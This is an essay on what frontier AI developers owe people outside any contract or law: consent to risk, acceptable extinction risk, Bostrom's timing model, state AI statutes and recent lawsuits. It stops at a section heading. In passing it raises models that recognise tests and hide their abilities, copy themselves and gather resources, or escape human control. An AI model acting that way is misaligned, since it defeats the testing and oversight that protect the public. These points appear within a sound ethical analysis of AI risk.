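# What the Public Can Claim from Frontier AI Developers Beyond Contract and Law

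## What a moral claim on a company is

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their formal obligations to the public come from the terms of service they agree with users and from safety laws that a few governments have passed. Philosophers, including some who work at these companies, have asked whether developers also owe something to people whom no contract or law covers. The possible obligations are to meet safety standards strict enough to protect people who never agreed to the danger, and to give them a share of the technology's benefits.

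Suppose a woman grows maize in a country with no AI statute. She has never used a chatbot or signed anything with a developer, and no regulator acts in her name. If a model helps somebody make a pathogen, she can die of it as easily as any subscriber can. If AI makes parts of the world several times richer, the money may never reach her district. What a company in San Francisco or London could owe her depends first on what "owing" means, and people use the word for several relations.

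### Claims and the duties that answer them

The standard vocabulary comes from law. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained that judges used "right" for several distinct things and drew bad inferences as a result. He suggested the word "claim" for a right in the strict sense. When one party has a claim, another always has a corresponding duty. If X has a claim that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty to X to stay off, and the claim and the duty are the same relation described from each side. If Y has no such duty, Y has what Hohfeld called a privilege, meaning freedom to act, and X has a "no-right".

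In his illustration, the owners of a salad tell a guest to eat it if he can, but do not agree to keep out of his way. Neither a guest who gets a forkful nor an owner who holds on to the dish wrongs anybody. Much of what the public now gets from AI companies is likewise permission, which is less than a claim. Anyone with a phone may use a free chatbot, and a company that has promised nothing about next month may close the free version then.

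Hohfeld also warned against reading too much into a liberty. A trader's freedom to trade does not by itself imply anything about what other people must do for him or refrain from doing. Whether they should have such duties is, he wrote, "ultimately a question of justice and policy". Similarly, a developer may be correct that the law leaves it free to train a model, but this shows only that it has no legal duty to refrain. It does not settle what the developer morally owes to the people the model might harm.

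Joel Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, took the idea into moral philosophy with a thought experiment. He imagined Nowheresville, a world where people are as kind as one likes and have duties, but nobody has rights. Motorists there stop at red lights because the law requires it, and they owe one another nothing. A driver injured in a collision has no grievance against the driver who hit her. Masters usually reward good servants, but a servant who gets no reward does not think to complain. These people lack the practice of claiming, or demanding something as their due, and Feinberg thought self-respect depends on it.

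The farmer could benefit a lot from AI in Nowheresville. A generous company might give her clinic a free diagnostic tool. If the company lost interest and withdrew it, she would be worse off, but nobody would have wronged her.

Feinberg gives some practical signs that a duty is owed to a particular person. That person can demand that the other party perform the duty, complain if they don't, or release them from it. That person should also receive any apology. A child who kicks his brother and apologizes only to his father has not understood whom he wronged. The same test applies to a developer that skips a safety check. It may have to answer to a regulator, but the people it endangered may have a complaint of their own.

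A person has a moral claim on another party when that party owes her something and would wrong her by withholding it, whether or not a law says so. Feinberg sometimes used "claim" for something weaker, a case good enough to deserve a hearing. The dispute between the farmer and the developer concerns the stronger sense. Philosophers call even this stronger kind of claim *pro tanto*, meaning that it has real weight but can be overridden by something weightier.

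### Good, owed and enforceable

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) begins with two inventions that test these distinctions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps. They hid the instrument for more than three generations to protect their business, while women and babies died in births that forceps might have eased. Forceps came into wider use only after the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn showed a similar device in 1723. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let other manufacturers use its patent on the three-point seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, without paying royalties. Estimates of the lives saved in the United States alone range from 250,000 to 350,000.

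Few people would hesitate over which of the two behaved better. But someone who condemns the Chamberlens could mean any of three things: that it would have been good of them to publish the design; that they owed it to women in obstructed labour, and so wronged each woman who died for want of it; or that somebody, perhaps the Crown, would have been entitled to seize the forceps and make them share. One can accept the first judgement and reject the other two. One can also think the family owed the design to those women and still deny that anyone could rightly have forced them to share it.

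Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on this last gap when they answer the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who denied that people who passively receive a public benefit must pay for it. They point out that his argument concerns obligations that others may enforce by coercion, so fairness might still require a contribution that it would be wrong to extract by force. Feinberg noticed a different gap, which is that a person can hold a valid claim without asserting it, because she does not know she has it or because the courts are broken or corrupt. "Enforceable" therefore covers both whether some institution will in fact compel the duty-bearer (the person, company or state that must meet the claim) and whether compulsion would be justified. No institution will compel a developer on the farmer's behalf, but compulsion might still be justified, and the company might still owe her something.

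A critic may show that sharing a technology would do enormous good and conclude, without further argument, that its owner has a duty to share it. A defender can make a similar mistake by concluding that the owner owes nothing because no law requires sharing.

A perfect duty requires a definite act toward a definite person, as when a borrower must repay a lender. An imperfect duty is just as binding but lets the duty-bearer choose how to meet it, and often whom to help. Feinberg's example is charity. We must give to some of the many people who qualify, but none of them can demand the gift as her due. If a developer's duty to spread benefits is like that, a company that paid for clinics in Peru and did nothing in the farmer's district would have met its duty, and the farmer would have no grounds for complaint.

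This matters for the view that *everyone* has a claim. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that positive human rights, such as rights to food and health care, generate imperfect duties if those duties fall on everyone directly, yet they still speak of claims. Imperfect duties and claims can go together, since someone who is free to choose how to fulfil a duty must still fulfil it. But the farmer would have nothing definite to demand until somebody worked out which company serves which people.

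### What contract and law already provide

Terms of service bind a developer and its users but give the farmer no claim. In Hohfeld's example, if the owner of a salad contracts with Y never to eat it, he owes that duty only to Y, and nobody else can object to his eating it. Contracts can be written to benefit outsiders. In Feinberg's example, a widow can collect on her husband's life insurance because the policy names her, although the insurer promised her nothing. But consumer terms of service do not ordinarily name non-users as beneficiaries.

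Legislation reaches further, and as of December 2026 three American states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. One of them, California's SB 53, is already in force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework saying which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, they must also publish transparency reports on their models, send the state summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. ZwillGen, another law firm, describes such incidents as model behaviour that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control over the system. The state's Attorney General enforces penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and whistleblowers can bring their own lawsuits if a developer violates their rights.

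An outsider gets much less. The farmer could read a framework online if she had an internet connection. She could not read an incident report, because those reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the legislative digest that CalMatters reproduces. The state will publish an anonymized, aggregated summary each year starting in January 2027.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 aligned it with California's law and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make and enforce rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. It is the first of these laws to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues,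 *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Here too, only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces those duties.

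The farmer does benefit from these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will run the same models in those states and across the country. People in other countries can benefit too. If an auditor in Illinois catches a flaw in a model sold worldwide, they are safer as well. But the farmer is protected in the same way as a pedestrian in Nowheresville, where drivers stop because the law requires it. She cannot bring the enforcement action or waive the developer's duty.

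The safety statutes leave open whether a developer that breaks them wrongs a member of the public as well as the state. State enforcement doesn't settle the question, since public prosecutors bring charges for assault even though the assault also wrongs the victim. In many countries she could also sue under general tort law, but only after she has been injured, and only in a court with jurisdiction over the company. Contract and legislation therefore give her no standing to demand safety in her own name before she is harmed, and no share in what the developers earn.

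### Responsibilities beyond national law

Governments have accepted, at least on paper, that companies have responsibilities beyond contract and law. In June 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which apply to every business, whatever its size, sector or location. Under the Principles, companies should avoid infringing human rights and should address the harms in which they are involved. This responsibility exists "over and above compliance with national laws", and a state's failure to meet its own obligations does not reduce it. Companies should also look for potential harms and consult the people who may be affected or, where that is impossible, credible independent experts.

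On this view, the lack of an AI statute in the farmer's country does not excuse a developer, and a risk to her life is plainly a potential harm to a human right. But the drafters wrote of a "duty" for states and a "responsibility" for companies, kept that responsibility distinct from legal liability, and said they did not intend to create new obligations in international law. The Council's endorsement shows that the idea of duties beyond law is respectable, but it does not show that the idea is correct.

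The Principles cover a company's responsibility to prevent and repair harm, but not to share gains, which the farmer might also want. A company may choose to support human rights in other ways, but doing so does not offset a failure to respect them elsewhere.

### The Central Claim

For the other half, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh published the boldest statement in July 2026. Their "Central Claim" is that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies. They support it with five arguments, ranging from human rights to justice in the world economy, and describe the case as *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it.

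The word "materially" sets a demanding standard. People must actually be in a position to enjoy the goods or services, not just have an opportunity to, so a free chatbot doesn't meet the standard for a farmer without internet access, which some two billion people lack. She may still benefit indirectly, through public services or redistribution of the money that the technology earns. In other respects, the thesis is more modest than the slogan that technology belongs to the world. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject only a moral claim to *exclusive* benefit, so inventors may receive more than other people do. The thesis also covers only technologies that are both transformational and beneficial, and it might not apply to advanced AI if AI turned out to be neither.

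Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish the Central Claim, which is a claim to benefit, from a right to a say in how a technology is governed and from a demand for measures to control its risks. They think the right and the demand are both probably sound for many advanced technologies, but the Central Claim includes neither. A developer could therefore satisfy it completely while exposing the farmer to a danger she never accepted and giving her no say in the matter.

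Both philosophers work at Google DeepMind, although their paper carries a note that it does not necessarily reflect the company's views. Their thesis does not seem self-serving at first, since their employer would be among the companies that owe something. But it leaves open what form the debt would take and allows that broad access through the market may sometimes be enough, a reading that a developer could accept fairly easily.

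### Five questions for any ground

Philosophers use "ground" to mean the fact that is supposed to give someone a claim. Exposure to danger or a company's promise might be a ground. The same five questions apply to each ground, and the Central Claim shows how much an answer can leave unsettled.

1. Who holds the claim? Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer "everyone". Most grounds pick out a smaller group, and the farmer may or may not be in it.

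2. Against whom? Feinberg observed that a right is both *to* something and *against* someone, and that either side can be vague. He granted that an unmet need is a kind of claim against the world, "even if against no one in particular", but he treated it as the seed of a right, since under scarcity there may be nobody with a duty to supply what is missing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh look to states and to "technologists", a class wide enough to take in engineers, executives, investors and policymakers. The farmer would need to know whether one developer owes her something, or all of them together, or her own government.

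3. To what? A safety test, compensation, cash, a free account and a vote are different things, and an argument for one of them may do nothing for the others. The Central Claim is to material benefit, in whatever form delivers it.

4. Up to what limit? A claim from need lapses once somebody has met the need, while other claims may grow with the developer's profits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh name no sum. In almost all cases that resemble today's world, they say, everyone is owed "something significant".

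5. Does it need a contribution? A contribution-based claim rests on what a person has put in, such as labour, taxes or data. A status-based claim rests on what she is, whatever she has put in. The Central Claim extends to people who made no direct material contribution to the technology, although one of the arguments for it appeals to contributions that nearly everybody makes. The farmer may turn out to have contributed something after all. If her claim rests on that alone, a neighbour who has contributed nothing has no claim.

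## The claim not to be put at risk without consent

The farmer can make her simplest claim by showing only that a company exposes her to a chance of death that she never accepted. Philosophers call this risk imposition. She need not have contributed anything to AI, and it does not matter whether she is rich or poor.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins by imagining you in the back seat of a taxi with your two closest relatives. A drawbridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You say no. If he had jumped without asking, you would have a complaint against him even if the car landed safely.

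Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release the model GPT-5. He notes three differences. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a new model escapes human control and kills people. The stakes are far higher on both sides, since a useful model does more good than five saved minutes, while some eight billion lives are in danger instead of four. And the driver asked for permission, which Altman had not done. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. The failure to ask surely does, but the higher stakes may not, because the benefits rise with the dangers, and someone who expects enormous benefits will think a taxi is the wrong comparison.

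OpenAI released GPT-5 without causing a catastrophe, but that doesn't show that the release was permissible. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) describes an engineer who lets a very heavy transport cross a bridge without reinforcing the bridge, which has a 50% chance of collapsing as a result. The bridge holds, but hardly anyone would conclude that she did the right thing.

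Spelled out, the argument for safety standards runs like this:

1. A person has a claim that others not expose her to a serious chance of death without her consent.
2. Developers that keep building more capable models expose everybody to such a chance.
3. They have not obtained everybody's consent, or anything that could stand in for it.
4. So they wrong the people they expose, unless something weightier overrides the claim.

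Most of the difficulty lies in saying how large a "serious" chance is and what could stand in for consent.

### How much risk is too much

Häggström allows for some level of risk. He observes that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. If GPT-5 had a 10⁻³⁰ probability of ending civilization, nobody should be concerned, so the acceptable limit must lie somewhere above that.

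Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He takes the figure seriously but doesn't rest his case on it, because decision theorists still disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply a tiny probability by a huge loss.

Hansson's work gives another reason to be careful with expected deaths. They are a good guide to seat-belt laws. If a region can expect 300 road deaths a year with compulsory belts and 400 without them, about 100 more people will die each year without the law, because chance evens out over many accidents. Extinction happens at most once, so chance has no opportunity to even out. A one-in-a-million gamble with humanity will kill either nobody or everybody, so the expected toll of 8,000 deaths only measures how seriously to take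 the gamble.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction we would accept in exchange for continuing to develop AI. He put his own at 2%, because many other things also threaten to wipe us out and AI might save us from them. This was the most risk he would accept, not his estimate of the actual risk. A 2% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

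Häggström declines to say what level of risk he would accept, but he warns against applying any such limit to each release separately. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably also acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The chance of surviving *n* such releases is 0.98ⁿ, so the total risk is about 18% after ten releases and passes 50% at the 35th.

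That sum is too simple because it treats each release as an independent gamble. Successive models resemble one another, so surviving one is some evidence about the next. Still, the lesson for a risk ceiling is sound. Keeping the total risk at 2% over 35 equally risky releases means allowing each only about 0.06%, or one chance in 1,700. No single company controls the total, so a ceiling that protects the farmer would have to cover the whole industry, and somebody would have to divide the permitted risk among competitors.

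A more basic limitation of the Faust parameter is that it reflects only one person's tolerance for risk. Aaronson can accept a 2% chance of death for himself, but not on the farmer's behalf.

### If everybody has a veto

In medicine, a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses to give informed consent. If the farmer had the same power over a frontier model, so would everyone else on Earth, and one refusal among eight billion people would stop the project. Häggström accepts that this amounts to a ban on any undertaking that affects large numbers of people, including much of the technology that made the world richer. But if people cannot opt out, they have not given informed consent in the medical sense. Philosophers who write about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, face the same problem.

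The problem also comes up in ordinary life. Hansson imagines a town where each resident can forbid the others to drive, because cars might kill her, and the others can forbid her to heat her house with coal, because the smoke might make them ill. He calls the result "a society of stalemates", and in it the farmer would lose her cooking fire.

Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher from the previous section, saw why defenders of strict rights cannot easily say that the right not to be endangered lapses below some probability of harm. In their tradition, stealing a penny violates the owner's rights just as stealing a fortune does. If a tiny certain harm counts, it is hard to see why a tiny chance of a large one should not, and the theory of rights gives no basis for choosing the threshold.

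Hansson therefore restates the problem as how to determine when something overrides each person's *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk by others. The stalemate in the veto problem shows that a claim against risk can't be absolute, but it doesn't defeat a pro tanto claim like this one.

We let people drive because the danger to any one pedestrian is small, and because most of those who create it are also exposed to it, in return for something they want. These reasons may justify a lot of risky conduct without justifying a chance of several percent that everyone dies. That chance is not small, and the farmer imposes no comparable risk on OpenAI's shareholders.

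### Consent by vote

Häggström's own substitute is collective consent. Developers would need the public's approval in elections where AI risk was central to the campaign and voters were well informed. In August 2025, he wrote that "we have none of this". He asked for more in a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, where he thinks it is reasonable to require consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

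He does not describe how anyone would collect this consent. National elections are the only means available, and they have begun to touch on the subject. When the Democrats won back Congress in November 2026, Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report, said that the result could bring "a moment of reckoning" for the industry. But the farmer cannot vote in American elections. American voters may have standing to accept a danger on behalf of other Americans, including the ones they outvote, because all of them are subject to the same government and can vote it out, but they have no such standing to accept it for the farmer.

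Even a world referendum would give a member of the public less protection than a patient, who can refuse treatment, because a majority could still risk her life over her objection. The best defence of voting is that when some people will be overruled whatever happens, a fair vote is a better way to decide who they are than a decision by a company's board.

Häggström cites press reports of polls from 2023 and 2025 as signs of a "silent majority" in the West that favors slowing down. But support for slowing down doesn't show how much danger people would accept. Häggström guesses that an average person offered a thousand-year life in exchange for some chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would find even a 1% chance too high. This guess isn't based on a survey, but a developer could pay for one.

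If collective consent is the right substitute, developers owe it to the public not to take the dangerous step until a legitimate vote permits it. They also owe voters the information needed to decide well, so they must publish test results and internal risk estimates that they would rather keep private.

### A fair system of risks

Hansson tests a series of rules, revising each one where it fails, and reaches an answer that does not depend on asking anyone.

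The first rule, which ordinary risk analysis follows, allows a risk whenever the total benefits outweigh it, even if one person bears the risk and another benefits. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Venting means ten expected deaths instead of 0.9, so under this rule the manager should send in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him.

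Requiring that the benefit go to the person at risk protects the repairman but forbids nearly everything else, including driving, since a stranger's driving doesn't benefit you. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks, so you may drive near me if I may drive near you. He then allows exchanges of different risks, as when each of us lives beside a factory whose product the other uses. At this stage of his argument, a risk is permissible if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

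A system could work to everyone's advantage and still have a lower class that does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be in the wilderness. Hansson's final rule is therefore that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless the exposure is part of an *equitable* system that works to her advantage.

A developer that accepts Hansson's rule must show that the farmer gains more from the whole arrangement than she risks, and that her share of the gains is fair. The next section covers whether money or access could make it fair. For safety, the important change is that the company has to justify exposing this particular woman, instead of showing that the risk is acceptable in the aggregate, as ordinary risk analysis requires.

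How much proof is enough depends on the consequences of being wrong, as an example from Hansson illustrates. You check a revolver, find it empty, and would say you know it is unloaded. Then somebody points it at your head and asks whether he may pull the trigger. It is reasonable to say no, because although the evidence is the same, being wrong would now kill you. Governments already apply a related idea, the precautionary principle, to hazards in general. In the version found in international treaties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) presents it, we may act against a danger, and often should, when there is good scientific reason to suspect it but no conclusive proof.

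The record of high-stakes projects on this point is discouraging. Before the first nuclear test, physicists on the Manhattan Project studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They judged it very unlikely, and the test went ahead in July 1945. In a report dated 1946, three of them still called further work on the question "highly desirable". Häggström compares this with OpenAI's handling of GPT-4. The company wrote in a 2023 report that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own and that the risks needed further research, and then released the model.

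Häggström wants developers to demonstrate before deployment that the risk is small, but he thinks their tests cannot do this and calls the procedure "strictly speaking, useless". No finite number of tests covers every situation a model will meet in use. A model clever enough to recognize a test might hide what it can do. The staff who run the tests are also exposed to a system that nobody has yet cleared.

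That goes too far. An imperfect test can still find a dangerous model, and a regulator who sees a model fail has a reason to stop it. But tests can't certify that a model's risk is anywhere near as low as one in 1,700. So outside testing, which the farmer could reasonably demand because companies should not evaluate their own models, will more often give grounds for stopping than for going ahead. If the burden of proof is on the developer and no available test can meet it, the developer owes a pause until someone invents better tests.

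### Principles that nobody could reject

Another tradition replaces actual consent with hypothetical agreement. John Rawls asked what social order people would choose if they did not know their own place in it, and he thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi set up nearly the same choice but argued that they would pick the order with the highest expected welfare. Neither argument settles much about AI. As Hansson points out, if everyone in the imagined group uses the same rule for decisions under risk, that rule determines the choice and their agreement adds nothing.

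T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is more useful here. On his view, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person's objection is considered separately and can't be combined with others, so sparing a million people a mild headache is no reason to let one person die.

Risk makes this hard to apply, because the strength of people's objections depends on whether we assess them before or after the outcome is known. The philosopher Johann Frick assesses them beforehand, based on each person's prospects. In one of his examples, a virus will kill a great many children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a lame leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Frick chooses the second because it gives every child better prospects, although with so many children some are practically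 certain to die. His critics say we should consider the objections of the children who will die, which are stronger than anyone's objection to a limp.

This dispute mostly disappears for extinction. In the vaccine case, each child's risk is tiny, but it is almost certain that some child will die. If AI kills everyone or no one, each person's chance of dying is the same as the chance that anyone dies. Frick's approach does change the force of Häggström's arithmetic. It doesn't allow people's objections to be added together, so the 8,000 expected deaths drop out, leaving a one-in-a-million chance of death for each person. An average person's chance of dying on any given day is about twenty times that. A contractualist might therefore accept a risk that looked grim when measured in expected deaths. At 2% or 10%, the farmer's own objection is strong enough without adding anyone else's.

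The legal philosopher John Oberdiek defends a right against being put at risk, even when no harm results. On his view, risk diminishes people's options, much as a hidden trap on a path takes away the safe way home whether or not anybody steps in it. This explains why the taxi passengers have a complaint after a safe landing, and why the farmer, who cannot escape the risk from frontier AI by moving, might have one now.

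The best-known objection to this family of views is that it proves too much. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualist principles either amount to aggregation under another name or work only in a few unusual cases. Applied to ordinary activities that put others at some risk, they would forbid all action, which returns us to the stalemate. She may well be right about driving and building houses, but a private company taking a noticeable chance of ending the human race is unusual enough to be one of the exceptions. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that Frick's version of contractualism also cannot explain why the eventual victims of permitted risks should receive compensation.

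Under the contractualist test, whether a developer may impose a risk depends on the alternatives. The farmer could not reasonably reject every principle that leaves her with some risk, but she could reject "build as fast as your rivals do" if a slower, safer rule were available and would burden others much less than the faster one might burden her. That implies a limit on what any one person has to bear, and a duty to slow down wherever doing so improves safety at little sacrifice. The strongest opponent of a long pause disputes how small that sacrifice would be.

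### The people who die in the meantime

Nick Bostrom did as much as any philosopher to make people take extinction by AI seriously. In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. A patient who refuses the operation will die anyway, only later. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from age-related and other medical conditions that a superintelligence might learn to cure.

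His simplest model has two options, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

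that is, whenever *x* is below about 97%. The answer depends heavily on the prize. If the technology added only 20 years, the limit would fall to a third.

Waiting can also make the launch safer, and Bostrom's next model weighs that against the deaths in the meantime. Call the initial risk *p*₀, the rate at which safety work shrinks it *r*, and the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch *m*₀ and *m*₁. The best time to launch is then

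*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately, if the formula gives zero or less. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a fifth of what remains each year. With Bostrom's death rates, the best moment comes after a little over three years. By then the risk of killing everyone is still nearly 10%. The model launches anyway, because from that point on waiting costs more expected years of life through ordinary deaths than it saves through extra safety.

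In Bostrom's model, giving less weight to distant years usually lengthens the wait, and so does assuming that people dislike risking the years they have. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, because researchers learn most about a system once they have it. He also models safety tests that cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one but do identify terrible systems. These tests improve the outcome on average, provided the people in charge respond to the results.

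The argument should trouble anybody who speaks for the farmer. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose from an early launch and the most to gain. A healthy professor in Gothenburg can wait 30 years for safer AI, but the farmer's mother can't. Bostrom thinks the timetable should be even faster if we give priority to the worst off.

Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper has "not a word about consent", and the surgery comparison makes this omission easy to see. A patient may accept a 10% risk of dying in surgery because it is his life, but a surgeon who operates against his will commits a crime, however good the odds. A frontier AI developer would be like a surgeon operating on eight billion people at once. Many of them are healthy children, whose interests, as Bostrom says, favour a longer wait.

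The simple model also adds up years of life without regard to who gets them. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk figure to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill most people could still raise the average if the survivors lived long enough. The decision to send in the repairman followed the same rule. If the new medicine never reaches the farmer's district, she gains nothing from a successful launch. She has 40 years either way, so the same inequality sets her limit on acceptable risk at zero.

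Bostrom does not offer *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as policy advice. Replying to readers online, he said that he would not endorse its perspective all things considered and called it one component of a more complex view. Häggström finds this evasive. The reply seems fair as a description of a model, but a model that covers only one component can't show that the gamble is permissible. It does show that delay has victims, and that a pause with no end date needs a justification too. A short pause at the most dangerous stage, with outside tests that can extend it, is compatible with Bostrom's calculations and with most of Häggström's criticisms of him.

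Another reason not to let developers pick the date is that self-interest may lead them to take more risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), an earlier model of the same choice, Damon Binder found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who care about their own survival should be willing to take riskier gambles.

### If a rival would build it anyway

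Developers can also reply that if one company stops, others will carry on, and the farmer will be in the same danger or worse. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause can backfire, since work may move to less scrupulous groups or less cooperative countries.

This is a weak excuse for adding to a danger. A factory that poisons a river cannot defend itself by saying that the factory next door would have used up the spare capacity. Häggström compares such reasoning to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

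The better version of the argument is that a careful company at the front makes everyone safer than if it withdrew. If this is true, the farmer has less to complain about, since the company lowers her total risk. But by Häggström's account, OpenAI began partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and then Anthropic and xAI each began out of distrust of OpenAI. Each set of founders thought the world would be safer with them in the race, and the result was a race among four companies. An outsider has no reason to accept the claim on a company's word.

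Even if the excuse is true, it covers only what competition forces the company to do. The company can still support rules that would bind its rivals. If it says it would slow down if others did, it owes the public a serious effort to bring that about.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause. By the standards of the theories above, the plan does well on outside testing and partly shifts the burden of proof. However, it provides for much less delay than many of Bostrom's scenarios, and people outside the United States would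 have no say in it.

Companies can also stop on their own, at least for a while. After Florida asked a court in September 2026 to restrain OpenAI, the company said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

### What the estimates are worth

All of this assumes that the danger is real. There is no record of past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate, so every estimate of the risk is somebody's degree of belief. Häggström puts the current risk "well into the realm of double-digit percentages" and admits that others can contest this.

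People inside the companies give similar figures. Amodei put the danger at 10 to 25% in 2023, and in 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which doesn't necessarily mean that everyone dies. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, although he considers current models low-risk. It also covered the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

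A sceptic can reply that these people share a culture and read the same books, and that talk of world-ending power is good advertising. That is a fair reason to distrust the numbers. If the true chance of extinction is one in a billion, the farmer's claim against it is weak under any theory of consent.

But a chief executive who publicly puts the chance of disaster at one in four cannot use the sceptic's reply and tell the farmer that the danger is too speculative to count. He needs a justification for exposing her to it if he believes his estimate, and he owes the public a correction if he doesn't. Where nobody knows the probability, as in the revolver example, that ignorance is a reason not to impose the risk.

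### The claim in court

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits took this sort of complaint to court. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they want an immediate injunction to stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. The injunction would limit capability as a proxy for risk, which nobody knows how to measure.

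Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own words. It cites a filing in which Anthropic said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. This weakens the view that the farmer should wait and sue if she gets hurt, because a large enough disaster would leave no money to collect, and the largest would leave no survivors.

The legal argument is narrower than the moral one. California has no law against putting humanity at risk, so the plaintiffs rely on its unfair competition statute, alleging that the companies threaten public health, create a public nuisance and interfere with other people's computer systems. For their own injury, Boston 25 News reports, they say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms AI threatens. This differs from the farmer's complaint, which is that she might die. A judge could accept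 all of the plaintiffs' claims without holding that a company wrongs a person by endangering her life without asking.

Earlier lawsuits made similar demands. In 2023, plaintiffs whose main complaint was about privacy asked a court to temporarily freeze OpenAI's products and their development, Courthouse News reported. In 2025, a resident of Hawaii sought an order keeping ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could demonstrate adequate safety measures, a burden of proof much like Häggström's. He described the case in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. OpenAI answered that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. This objection has some merit, since a single judge's decision is a poor substitute for a vote. But the plaintiff sued only after his attempts to get a state law passed had failed, and he saw no sign that Congress or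 the president meant to act.

States have more leverage. In a September motion, Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending when the nonprofits sued. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking an order against developing self-improving AI unless the company can ensure that it is aligned with human values. Taken literally, such an order would require proof of safety before development, which no developer can yet provide.

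## Whether a share of the benefits can pay for the risk

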